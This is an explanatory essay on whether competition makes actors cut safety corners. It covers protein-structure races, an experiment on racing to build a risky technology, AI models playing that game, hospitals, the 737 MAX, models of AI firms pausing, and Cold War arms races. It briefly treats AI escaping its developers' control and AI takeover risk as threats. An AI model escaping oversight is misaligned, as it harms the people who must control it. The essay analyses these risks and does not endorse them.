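To estimate which projects would attract rivals, Hill and Stein predicted how often other scientists would cite each structure. They used only what a scientist could know before starting, such as the species, the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. The predictions were rough, explaining about 18 percent of the variation in how the structures ranked. Hill and Stein then compared promising proteins (the 90th percentile of predicted citations) with unpromising ones (the 10th), using about 16,000 structures from ordinary university and company laboratories, each the first for its protein.

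Promising proteins were about 60 percent more likely than unpromising ones to have two teams working on them at the same time, though only about one in ten did. Teams finished the promising structures two and a half months sooner than the unpromising ones, which typically took 1.8 years. The time saved may be larger, because the database doesn't record how long scientists spent growing their crystals. The promising structures also scored 0.7 standard deviations lower on quality. If the scores follow a bell curve, a typical promising structure was worse than roughly three quarters of the unpromising ones.

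### Whether competition was the cause

When Hill and Stein allowed for protein size, the gap in quality shrank by only a tenth, so little of it arises because promising proteins are larger and harder to model. The gap was still about 0.5 standard deviations between different projects by the same scientist, so careless scientists choosing glamorous projects can't fully explain it either.

Hill and Stein also looked at scientists with less reason to race. Since the early 2000s, publicly funded "structural genomics" groups have tried to cover as many kinds of protein as possible, including ones that few others study. These groups publish papers on only 19 percent of their structures, compared with 83 percent for other laboratories. They also share credit more equally, according to *Race to the bottom*, a summary of the research for the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research.

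The structural genomics groups and the ordinary laboratories did equally good work on unpromising proteins. On promising ones, the structural genomics groups took slightly longer than usual, while the ordinary laboratories hurried. Quality fell at both as proteins became more promising, but about two and a half times as steeply in the ordinary laboratories. Hill and Stein attribute the difference, 0.4 standard deviations, to competition. The decline among the structural genomics groups may mean that promising proteins are harder in some way that size doesn't capture, or that these groups also race a little.

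People who care less about credit may choose to join structural genomics groups, so this comparison can't fully separate what scientists want from what their jobs reward. Comparing projects by the same scientist separates the two better, because the scientist's standards presumably stay the same. Scientists did worse work on projects where rivals were more likely. This supports the precaution claim and suggests that scientists who would rather do careful work still cut corners under pressure.

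However, when Hill and Stein could confirm that two teams had been working on a protein at the same time, its structure appeared about five months sooner than others but was hardly any worse. Their explanation is that scientists work in secret, so they respond to the competition they expect rather than the actual competition. To get around this, Hill and Stein compared human proteins, which attract more rivals because of their medical uses, with those of other species. The extra competition was associated with structures that appeared about two months sooner and were 0.2 standard deviations worse. This is good evidence only if human proteins don't differ in some other way that affects quality.

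Hill and Stein also ran an experiment, which avoids these problems but relies on what scientists say they would do. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project and randomly told them that a rival team was either very likely or very unlikely. Those told that a rival was likely said they would finish in 11 months on average, compared with 17 months for the others. But their score on an index of six checks, which included proofreading and reviewing the literature, was only 3.4 percent lower. The drop was 5 to 10 percent for the most substantial checks, such as repeating the main experiment.

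The imagined rival affected speed much more than precautions. Some of the extra speed may come from working longer hours or putting other projects aside. But scientists may not like to admit that they would skip checks, even in an anonymous survey. More than 8,000 scientists answered a wider version of the survey, with similar results in most of the other fields.

### The cost of doing it again

A rough structure may be good enough to show what a protein does, but designing a drug to fit the protein takes more detail. One rule of thumb is that drug design requires a resolution of 2.5 angstroms or better. About 35 percent of the ordinary laboratories' structures were less detailed than that.

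Other scientists later made up for about three quarters of the quality loss that Hill and Stein attribute to racing. When someone improved on a structure, the first improvement came 3.1 years later on average. These improvements were also expensive because a better protein structure usually requires new crystals and a new experiment, whereas scientists could fix many of the errors in the draft genomes by adding to the data they had.

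Hill and Stein estimated the cost of repeat structures since 1971 by multiplying their number by the cost of solving one. They counted between 19,000 and 55,000 repeats, depending on the definition, and assumed each cost $80,000 to $160,000. The total is between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion, compared with $3 billion for the Human Genome Project.

The top of that range is probably too high, because it counts every repeat, including those that were no better than the original. Counting only repeats that improved quality gives $1.5 billion to $3.3 billion. This estimate still assumes that nobody would have redone these structures if the first team had taken its time. On the other hand, none of the figures includes the cost of delays to new drugs.

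Structural biologists once had a custom that reduced the pressure. When a team announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, others usually left it to solve the structure. As the field grew and fewer unsolved proteins remained, the custom became too hard to enforce, and scientists now keep quiet about their work.

### A race for two pounds

In Fernández Domingos and Han's online race, two players represented rival companies. In each round, safe development moved a player one step, and unsafe development moved them one and a half steps and paid more. The game lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

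A winner who had chosen unsafe development could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's choices that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. For instance, a winner who chose unsafe development half the time under a 60 percent maximum had a 30 percent chance of a setback.

The table below shows average earnings, calculated from the rules, for a game of nine rounds, the expected length. The last column shows the share of choices after the first round that were unsafe, among the 338 people in the main analysis.

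| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | One unsafe choice against a safe rival | Actual unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 | 56% |

Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered two predictions before collecting any data, and the data supported neither. They expected people to act more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected people's choices in a separate gambling task to predict how often they chose unsafe development.

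The higher maximum risk may have made no difference because a single unsafe choice could be so profitable. At 60 or 90 percent, two players who were always unsafe earned far less than two who were always safe. But a player with a safe rival could raise their expected earnings by more than two thirds with one unsafe choice, because a half-step lead was enough to win the whole prize. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 percent group later, after the first results differed from their model. People in that group chose unsafe development somewhat more often, so the size of the risk had some effect.

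Fernández Domingos and Han also found that a player's odds of choosing unsafe development more than doubled if their opponent had chosen it in the previous round. Players who had fallen behind seemed to take more risks than players who were ahead.

These findings are exploratory, meaning the researchers decided what to look for after seeing some of the results. Anyone who checks enough patterns will find a few that are due to chance. Registering a prediction guards against this because the researchers must name the pattern in advance. An exploratory finding is a good reason to run another experiment, but it deserves less confidence than a registered prediction that came true.

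The response to the opponent is the more believable of the two findings. It was strong in several versions of the analysis, and it matches the results of many repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments, in which people tend to copy each other's last move. The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, barely reached the usual threshold for statistical significance in one version and missed it in another. In the type of analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance, both effects narrowly missed the threshold.

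The experiment also can't show whether competition made people less careful, because everyone had a rival, so there was no comparison with people who developed the technology alone. A setback cost players only their own earnings, so nobody had to choose between winning and someone else's safety.

### The same race with AI players

In August 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse* reported how seven AI models played this game. In the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 17 percent of the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 33 percent, and Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83 percent. People chose it 56 percent of the time. Individual people ranged from almost always safe to almost always unsafe, while most models stayed within a much narrower range.

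The researchers also added a sentence to the instructions that described the company's executive, on a six-step scale from very cautious to very willing to gamble. With the rewards unchanged, moving from the cautious end of the scale to the other raised the rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. This counts against the strong intent claim for AI players, since changing what the player was supposed to want greatly changed how it played. It is weaker evidence about people, whose willingness to gamble had almost no connection with how they played. But the gambling task measured a mild preference that nobody had told them to act on.

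It isn't clear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested this thoroughly only on a small model that was not among the seven. That model recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time. The researchers also ran races with three, four and five players, using two of the seven models. Neither became steadily more or less safe as the number of players grew, but the payoffs changed too, so this is a poor test of the effect of competition.

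### Garages, hospitals and the 737 MAX

Real firms also have customers, who may reward care or punish it. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed, which gave them a reason to be lenient. Car owners want to pass, and most of the people who breathe the extra pollution are not the garage's customers.

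Competition had the opposite effect on English hospitals. In 2006 the National Health Service began to let patients choose among hospitals for planned treatment. It paid hospitals a fixed price for each treatment, so they could attract patients by being better but not by being cheaper. *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues, 2011) found that deaths from heart attacks then fell faster in areas with more competition. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) also found fewer deaths in such areas, and no increase in costs.

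Critics of the first study, including the public health researcher Allyson Pollock, objected that people having a heart attack don't shop around for a hospital. Cooper and colleagues had used heart attack deaths as a sign of how well a hospital was run overall, which is reasonable but makes the link to patient choice indirect.

Under an earlier reform in England, in the 1990s, hospitals competed for contracts from local health authorities and family doctors, and could negotiate their prices. *Competition and Quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2008) found that competition shortened waiting times but raised the death rate from heart attacks. The buyers could see how long patients waited, but the government didn't publish hospitals' death rates until 1999. Hospitals seem to have shortened waits at the expense of aspects of care that buyers couldn't see.

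Fixed prices may have helped the later reform, but they can't be enough, because New York also limits what garages can charge for a test. The results make more sense if competition improves quality when the people choosing can see it and want it. Patients want to survive, and by 2006 they and their doctors had better information about hospitals. Car owners wanted a lenient test, and the state, which wanted a strict one, couldn't easily tell which passing cars should have failed.

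The protein structures show that being able to check quality isn't enough to prevent corner-cutting if the rewards go to whoever is first. Any biologist can look up a structure's resolution, but journals still favored the team that finished first.

Buyers and regulators also need to see a product's quality before it causes harm, and with Boeing's 737 MAX they did not. In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its best-selling airliner with more efficient engines. Boeing had been considering a new plane to replace its 737. But in the summer of 2011, when American Airlines was about to place a large order with Airbus, Boeing decided to put new engines on the existing 737 instead, which was quicker and cheaper.

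The larger engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down automatically. The software relied on a single sensor at a time. After bad sensor readings, it helped cause two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

Competition affected what Boeing disclosed about the plane as well as its schedule. Airlines wanted a plane that their 737 pilots could fly without expensive simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if such training was needed. This gave Boeing a reason to play down what was new. It left the software out of the pilots' manual and did not tell key officials at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that it had made the software more powerful, so neither the airlines nor those officials could judge the danger.

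A single case can't show what Boeing would have done without a rival. In 2020 the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure listed the pressure to compete with the A320neo among the causes of the 737 MAX crashes. But it also blamed poor assumptions about how pilots would react, Boeing's concealment of information, and the FAA's practice of leaving much of its safety oversight to Boeing employees. Airbus was in the same race, and the A320neo has had no comparable disaster. Boeing lost around $20 billion while the 737 MAX was out of service, but only after both crashes.

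## Why competitors who want to stop may keep going

In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, players tended to follow an opponent into unsafe development. Rivals might also follow each other in stopping. When Demis Hassabis said he would probably back a joint pause, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement." In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh examine why firms may keep going even when they would all prefer to stop.

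### When a firm would stop

In one model, two firms develop a dangerous technology at the same steady speed. Each decides when to stop and can't start again. A firm's profit rises as its own technology improves and falls as its rival's does. As long as either firm is still developing, a disaster could end both firms' profits for good. The chance of disaster at any moment depends only on how advanced the leading firm's technology is. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning money from what they have built.

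A firm whose rival has just stopped should stop too if another month of development would raise all its future profits by 3 percent but carries a 5 percent chance of disaster. It should continue only while the proportional gain in profit exceeds the hazard rate.

In one of the paper's examples, with time in years, the hazard rate starts at 0.2 a year and doubles about every 21 months. Better technology raises a firm's profit at a rate of 30 percent a year by enlarging its market. When the firms are level, the one that moves ahead also gains at a rate of 50 percent a year by taking customers from the other. The table applies the stopping rule to these numbers.

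| | Stopping point (years) | Hazard rate at that point | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms deciding together | 1.0 | 0.3 | 22% |
| One firm whose rival never advances | 1.9 | 0.43 | 44% |
| Two rivals who see each other stop | 3.5 | 0.8 | 78% |

Two firms deciding together would stop when the hazard rate reached 0.3, because customers that one takes from the other add nothing to their joint profit. But until the hazard rate reaches 0.8, each firm would go on even if its rival stopped. Between those two rates, they are in something like a prisoner's dilemma. After 3.5 years, they are in an assurance game, in which each would stop if it were confident that the other would too. Only the hazard rate changes over this time, and the firms' goals stay the same.

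### How quickly a firm learns that its rival has stopped

The race in this example ends by 3.5 years if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and if both are rational and know this about each other. At that point, a firm left racing alone would choose to stop. Each firm therefore knows that if it stops, its rival will immediately stop too, and that both are better off stopping than going on. Firms can stop earlier in some versions of the model, but never before the point at which a firm would stop if its rival never advanced.

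A firm might not learn for months that a rival has ended a secret project. Until the firm finds out and stops too, the rival loses customers and remains exposed to the danger.

To study this delay, Fudenberg and Koh use an example in which the technology is already so dangerous that each firm would stop if the other did. The hazard rate is 1 a year, so if the race continues, disaster comes after a year on average. Each firm expects future profits worth 10 times its current annual profit if both stop now, 1.18 times if both race until disaster, and 0.74 times if it stops but its rival never does.

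If firms take more than 15 years on average to notice that a rival has stopped, racing forever is an equilibrium. Neither firm gains by stopping first, because a disaster will probably happen before the other responds. Both stopping at once is also an equilibrium, so slow detection makes disaster possible but not inevitable.

With faster detection, every equilibrium ends with both firms stopping. Each would still like the other to stop first, because the last to stop ends up with better technology. But the extra lead is small if a firm soon learns that its rival has stopped, so it isn't worth holding out for long. Fifteen years is very slow, which suggests that even poor monitoring could be enough if the firms were sure of each other and the danger was this high.

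### How much trust a firm needs

Firms usually can't be sure that their rivals are willing to stop. Fudenberg and Koh therefore let each firm suspect that its rival will never stop, whatever the rival learns. A rival might behave this way because its managers don't believe in the danger. Trust here means the probability a firm assigns to its rival being willing to stop.

If firms take two years on average to notice a stop, the same example has three ranges of trust:

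- Below about 9 percent, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even if both firms are in fact willing to stop.
- Between 9 and 17 percent, willing firms may either stop at once or race forever. Both are equilibria, because neither firm dares to stop first but each would stop if it expected the other to stop at the same time.
- Above 17 percent, racing forever becomes less likely as trust rises. At 50 percent trust, two willing firms race forever with a probability of at most 4 percent.

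The thresholds are low because the technology is so dangerous that a firm gives up little by stopping. With a hazard rate of 0.6 instead of 1, the formulas give a threshold of 38 percent, below which every equilibrium ends in disaster. So firms need more trust to stop when the danger is lower, even though both would still prefer to stop together.

### Why faster detection can make stopping harder

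Two firms that are willing to stop can end the race by both stopping on an agreed date, without waiting for proof that the other has stopped. Or one can stop first and wait for the other to find out and follow. Faster detection helps the firm that stops first, because its rival follows sooner. But faster detection also makes it more tempting for a firm to ignore an agreed date and keep racing until it has proof that its rival has stopped.

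The table shows what each choice is worth at 8 percent trust, as a multiple of current annual profit. In the first two columns of values, a willing rival stops on the agreed date, and in the last it waits for proof. If nobody stops, racing is worth 1.18.

| Average time to notice a stop | Stop on the agreed date | Ignore the date and wait for proof | Stop first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.48 | 1.45 | 0.89 |
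| 1 year | 1.48 | 1.63 | 1.06 |
| 3 months | 1.48 | 1.80 | 1.29 |

With a three-year delay, a firm that expects its rival to stop on the agreed date does slightly better by stopping then too. With a one-year delay, it does better by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped. The rival reasons the same way, so the agreement collapses. Neither firm will stop first, because the payoff from doing so is 1.06, compared with 1.18 from racing on, so both race until disaster. With a three-month delay, an agreed date still doesn't work, but stopping first is better than racing forever.

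At this level of trust, stopping is impossible when the average delay is between about six months and two and a half years. A government that cut the delay from three years to one could therefore make disaster certain, though a further cut to three months would make stopping possible again. In this example, faster detection can rule out stopping only when trust is between about 7 and 12 percent.

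### Pauses that firms can reverse

In the model, companies that stop development cannot restart, but real AI companies can. Fudenberg and Koh expect that if restarting were possible in the model, the threat of it could either prolong a race or help end it early. They explore this in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where safety research advances steadily and the danger comes from developing technology faster than that research can keep up.

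When the danger is low, firms that start level with safety research can't sustain a permanent slowdown. At intermediate levels of danger, they may either race or keep pace with safety research. When the danger is high enough, always racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader whose rival always races would gain by pausing briefly. The time without danger is worth more to the leader than the part of its lead it gives up.

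Secrecy matters most at intermediate levels of danger. If a firm can hide its newest models until it releases them, it can build up a lead before its rival responds. At these levels, restraint therefore lasts only if the delay before release is short enough. At high levels of danger, restraint can be an equilibrium no matter how long the delay is.

However, more danger doesn't always encourage restraint. In *Racing to Ruin*, the danger ends when development does. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a technology that stays dangerous after everyone has stopped working on it. Stopping can't remove the danger that already exists, so the decision to stop depends on how much danger further development would add. Firms that already face a high chance of ruin have less to lose and may race for longer.

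### Winning the prize and sharing the danger

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms race partly to take profit from each other and partly because each ignores the danger it creates for its rival. Gan separates these two forces in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In Gan's model, three companies start with AI that can automate the engineering of new AI models, and the race ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable. Going slower gives safety research more time to reduce the danger.

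The prize for commercial leadership is worth half of what the companies together can expect to own at the end. A company that arrives a year before two rivals that arrive together has a 55 percent chance of winning it, compared with one third if all three arrive at the same time.

Each month a company saves raises its expected payoff by about 2.75 percent. Only 0.25 percentage points of this come from having the money sooner, and the other 2.5 from better odds of winning the prize. A company that delays by a month alone removes only a third of the hazard that all three companies would remove by delaying together. It will therefore delay alone only if a month's delay by all three would cut the total hazard by at least 3 × 2.75, or about 8.3 percentage points.

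A common rule that makes all three companies delay together doesn't change who wins the prize. The only loss comes from getting the money later, so the delay is worthwhile even if it cuts the hazard by as little as 0.25 points. The table shows how much this difference matters.

| | Share of computing power spent on capability | Months to finish | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
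| Racing, but each company counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| Separate choices, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

The 6 percent figure assumes that the companies spend 5 percent of their computing power on safety research. If they spent 25 percent, the risk under a common rule would be about 4 percent.

Removing the prize for speed eliminates 63 of the 69 percentage points of risk that separate racing from the common rule. If the companies already count all the danger they add, removing the prize eliminates only 27 points. The prize has a larger effect when companies ignore some of the danger, because a company that counts only a third of it needs only a third as much reward to make the same risk worthwhile. The average of the two estimates is 45 points, or 65 percent of the gap.

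### Which numbers Gan assumed

The 18 months and the 75 percent risk are assumptions that Gan took from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also took the number of companies from the proposals, and used their figure of about 40 percent risk under regulation to estimate how quickly safety research reduces the danger. The AI Futures Project gave these numbers only "for the sake of example."

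Gan also assumed that racing companies use half their computing power on capability, and calculated how strongly the prize must reward speed for this to be their best choice. The model's results, 69 months and a 6 percent risk, depend on all these assumptions. The calculation can't show that a prize actually drives AI companies to race this hard.

Gan repeated the calculation with a 25 percent risk from racing, which matches one forecasting group's 2022 estimate of the chance of an AI takeover by 2100. The common rule then lowers the risk to 3.8 percent and lengthens the race from 18 to about 48 months. The prize explains only 44 percent of the gap on average, so the hazard externality explains more of it. If the risk from racing is below about 12 percent, the companies would race at least as fast as Gan assumes even if speed did not improve their chances of winning the prize.

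So a common rule would slow the race greatly at either level of risk, but how much the prize matters depends on how dangerous the technology is, which nobody knows. The rule is also the best one for the three companies rather than for society, because Gan leaves out customers' gains from getting better AI sooner and any losses from a catastrophe that fall on people outside the companies.

### What one company can achieve alone

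If one company slows to the pace the common rule would set, its rivals cut the share of computing power they spend on capability only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is about a quarter of the reduction the common rule would achieve.

Even this improvement comes mostly from having one fewer company racing. If the rivals ignored the slowdown, the risk would still fall to about 61 percent. The careful company's chance of winning the prize drops from one in three to about 1 percent. If the prize were smaller, its rivals might respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up.

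A voluntary promise by all three to go at the slower pace wouldn't last either, because each would gain by breaking it. Gan expects the same problem with the White House accord of September 2026, under which AI companies agreed to safety audits but not to a limit on speed.

In the model, one way to slow the race without limiting speed directly is for every company to immediately publish everything it learns about making AI more capable, so that none can get ahead. Each company's research would also make its competitors' AI more dangerous to everyone, including that company, so it would have to take into account all the danger it added. The companies would then choose the same pace as under the common rule.

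This result depends on everyone publishing everything immediately. The public genome laboratories released their data daily, but Celera could use it without doing the same. Gan points out that AI companies would also publish late, keep some research private, and help foreign rivals. The danger in the model is AI escaping its developers' control, so the result doesn't count the harm people could do with published methods.

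### How long a pause can last

Even if rivals can see each other pause, they still need time to respond if one secretly restarts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one of them six months behind. At first, the trailing country would need 12 months to catch up in secret, because most of its progress comes from copying the leader. But both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so after two years the trailing country could catch up in less than six months.

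The less time the leader has to respond, the more both countries must spend on monitoring to deter cheating. In Gan's example, the pause remains worthwhile for both countries for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, and doubling it makes the agreement impossible from the start. These figures depend on assumed costs and benefits, but the example shows how an agreement could fail even if neither country's intentions changed.

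### What this means for the intent claim

The firms in these models care only about their own payoffs. If they also cared about harm to others, they could stop much sooner. Suppose both firms in the first example considered a disaster twice as bad as losing their own profits. By the same stopping rule, each would be ready to stop once the hazard rate reached 0.4 instead of 0.8. They would stop after 1.7 years instead of 3.5, and the chance of disaster would fall from 78 to 39 percent.

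A joint stop works only if each firm can see the other stop and trusts it to follow. A firm that can't see whether its rival has stopped, or doubts that its rival ever would, may keep racing even though it would prefer that both stop. At lower levels of danger, a firm that cares mostly about profit wouldn't stop even if its rival did.

Competitors' intentions can therefore change the outcome when the danger is high and the competitors can see and trust each other's restraint. Otherwise, their intentions may matter little. Even if Hassabis and Amodei both meant what they said in January 2026, their companies could still race to disaster if each man thought the other was probably bluffing.

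## How mistaken beliefs about rivals start races between states

If a state stops first and its rival never does, it may lose a war, whereas a company would lose customers. No higher court can enforce an agreement between states. The political scientist Robert Jervis explained how these conditions can draw two states into an arms race that neither wants.

### The security dilemma

People can usually protect themselves without frightening their neighbors, for example by putting bars on their windows. Jervis (1978) points out in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that states find this harder. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy that could do this could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. The security dilemma is that much of what a state does to make itself safer makes others less safe, whether or not the state intends this.

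Governments make this worse when they assume that everyone knows their weapons are for defense. If a rival then objects or arms itself, they conclude that it is planning an attack. In 1949 US Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the Senate that the NATO treaty threatened only aggressors. Any nation that felt threatened, he said, should remember the biblical saying that the guilty flee when nobody is chasing them. Someone who reasoned this way would take Soviet fear of the treaty as a sign of guilt, even if the Soviet Union had no plans to attack.

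Jervis also quotes a British army memo from 1903 about building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain alone built one, it would gain a defensive advantage, and if Russia alone did, it would gain an offensive one. If both did, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a lot of money for nothing. The memo recommended building, without mentioning the possibility that neither country would build.

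The more a state would lose by holding back while its rival races, the surer it must be that its rival will hold back too. In the bicycle companies' assurance game, being careful while the rival raced was worth 0, and a company did better to hold back if it was more than 50 percent sure that its rival would. If that outcome were worth −10 to a state, because the loser might be conquered, the state should hold back only if it is more than about 92 percent sure. Two peaceful states could easily be less sure of each other than that.

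Governments can also be too trusting. British leaders were inclined to believe that Hitler had only limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of what they thought had caused the First World War. Jervis notes that their policy would have suited a Germany that was merely insecure, but was disastrous against the Germany they faced.

### The German atomic bomb

German scientists split uranium in 1938, and many physicists in the United States thought Germany might be two years ahead in building a bomb, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Alsos Mission* (2014). In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the American project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they could be expected to drop atomic bombs on the United States in 1943. Compton had no intelligence about German work (Wellerstein, 2015, *When did the Allies know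 there wasn't a German bomb?*). He assumed that the Germans were as clever and well informed as his own side. His fear seems to have been genuine, but it also helped his case for speeding up the American project.

Compton was right about what the Germans knew, but he wrongly expected them to make a bomb a priority. At about the time he was writing, they decided not to, because they thought a bomb would take an immense effort and that the Americans were very unlikely to succeed either. They kept only a modest research program on reactors. Each side had assumed that the other would reach the same conclusion it had.

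By the end of 1943 British intelligence, which had a spy at a German scientific publisher, had concluded that Germany's atomic bomb program was making no significant progress. The British could easily track the movements of its best-known physicist, Werner Heisenberg, and saw no sign of the industrial effort that a bomb would require. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the American bomb program, replied in January 1944 that he agreed a German bomb was unlikely. But he would not disregard the possibility until someone had explained away the remaining evidence for it, such as reports that Germany had enough uranium.

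In November 1944, an Allied team searching captured laboratories found "irrefutable documentary evidence" that Germany had no atomic weapons, according to its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit (quoted in the US Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*). Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, still had doubts until April 1945, when the team captured about 1,100 tons of uranium ore.

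Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, joined the project to deter Hitler from using a bomb. By his own account, he heard Groves say at dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. He was unhappy but carried on because he "could not be sure that the Germans would not find a shortcut," as *Joseph Rotblat* quotes him. When he learned in late 1944 that the Germans had given up, he asked to leave. According to Wellerstein, he was the only scientist at Los Alamos who did. The laboratory's intelligence chief insisted that he tell nobody his reason, so he said he was worried about his wife in Poland.

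Some of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined mainly because of Germany. In *Rotblat Account*, he gives several reasons why they stayed. Most often they wanted to find out whether their calculations were right. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, or feared for their careers. He thought most scientists had no moral qualms and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

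In Fudenberg and Koh's main model, a firm in a dangerous enough race will stop once it sees that its rival has. But the Manhattan Project kept going because the United States now had reasons besides Germany to want the bomb. It was still fighting Japan, and Groves was already treating the Soviet Union as the next rival. In March 1945, at his request, more than 600 American bombers destroyed a German nuclear plant that Soviet troops were going to reach first. Fear of Germany, which Wellerstein considers reasonable until 1942, helps to explain why the project started so fast, but not why it continued in 1945.

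### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Two months later it launched the first satellite, Sputnik. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said in 1959 that his country was mass-producing ICBMs. Many Americans came to believe in a "missile gap" that favored the Soviets, and the gap became a major theme of John F. Kennedy's 1960 presidential campaign.

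The table shows how many ICBMs American officials thought the Soviet Union would have, or already had, in 1961. The 1960 forecasts are from Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, which the CIA published. The June 1961 figure is the main official estimate, from State Department records, though officials' estimates at the time ranged from "a few" to 125. The September figures are from the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, told The Real News Network what he had heard about General Thomas Power, who commanded America's nuclear bombers and missiles.

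| Who made the estimate | When | Soviet ICBMs or launchers in 1961 |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy | 1960 | about 50 |
| Air Force | 1960 | about 200 |
| Main official estimate | June 1961 | 50–100 |
| General Power | August 1961 | 1,000 |
| Main official estimate | September 1961 | 10–25 |
| Air Force | September 1961 | about 50 |

The true number was probably four, the figure that The American Prospect (1994) gives. Bird and Bird report that the first Soviet ICBM was so unwieldy that the Soviets deployed it at only one site.

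The Air Force had the most to gain from a large Soviet threat, because it would receive much of the money spent to counter that threat. Bird and Bird think this biased its estimates. Robert McNamara, who became Kennedy's secretary of defense in January 1961, said in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that the Air Force had made its estimate in good faith. Both accounts could be right, since people with little evidence can sincerely believe what suits them. Khrushchev's bluff backfired. After the Soviet launches of 1957, the United States started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programs at once.

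The truth was hard to discover sooner because American intelligence had to photograph everywhere that missiles might be to show that the Soviet Union had few. U-2 spy planes could cover only part of the country, and President Dwight Eisenhower stopped the flights for 16 months at the height of the controversy, partly because of Soviet protests. In August 1960 the first successful spy satellite took more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights had. By the following summer, satellites had covered enough of the country to settle the question, and a Soviet colonel spying for the West had reported that Khrushchev's claims were false.

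McNamara said he found within three or four weeks of taking office that the gap favored the United States. He was counting bombers as well as missiles, so his finding is consistent with the higher official estimates later that year. He recalled that the United States had about 6,000 strategic warheads and the Soviet Union about 300.

The American buildup continued despite the discovery. McNamara decided to buy 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs. The general in charge of the nuclear forces wanted 10,000 and the head of the Air Force wanted 3,000, but Carl Kaysen, a White House adviser, thought the country could manage with perhaps 400. McNamara bought more than that because the missiles would take five to seven years to arrive, so he planned for the "most probable worst case" of what the Soviets could build in that time. In December 1962 he told Kennedy to take the requirement for strategic forces and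 "double it and buy it," according to Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014).

In his *Mutual Deterrence* speech five years later, McNamara (1967) argued that a buildup by either side necessarily triggers a reaction from the other, "whatever be our intentions." This is almost the strongest form of the claim that intentions cannot stop a race. But McNamara also said that security depends on "assuming a worst plausible case." If both sides plan this way, and each needs more missiles whenever the other might build more, they may never reach a number at which both feel safe. The reaction that McNamara called necessary therefore came partly from his own planning rule, and Kaysen would have used a different one.

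Harold Brown, who later became secretary of defense, thought the Soviets built up their forces whether or not the United States did. If he was right, buying only 400 Minuteman missiles would have saved money but wouldn't have slowed the Soviet buildup.

Ellsberg had been so sure that war was coming that he didn't join RAND's generous pension plan. In his memoir, *The Doomsday Machine*, he writes that the new estimate destroyed the basis for years of his work. The Soviets could have built many more missiles in the four years after their first test, and because they hadn't, he began to doubt that they were seeking world conquest. He concluded that he and his colleagues had worked conscientiously "on a wrong problem" and had made the world less safe.

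However, a small number of missiles is weak evidence of peaceful intentions. According to the September 1961 estimate, the Soviets had decided to build only a few of their cumbersome first ICBMs while they developed a better one. American analysts still thought the Soviets wanted several hundred ICBMs. The Soviets also had about 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within range of Europe. The Americans were wrong about how soon the Soviets would have a large ICBM force, but they may have been right that the Soviets wanted one.

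### Soviet biological weapons

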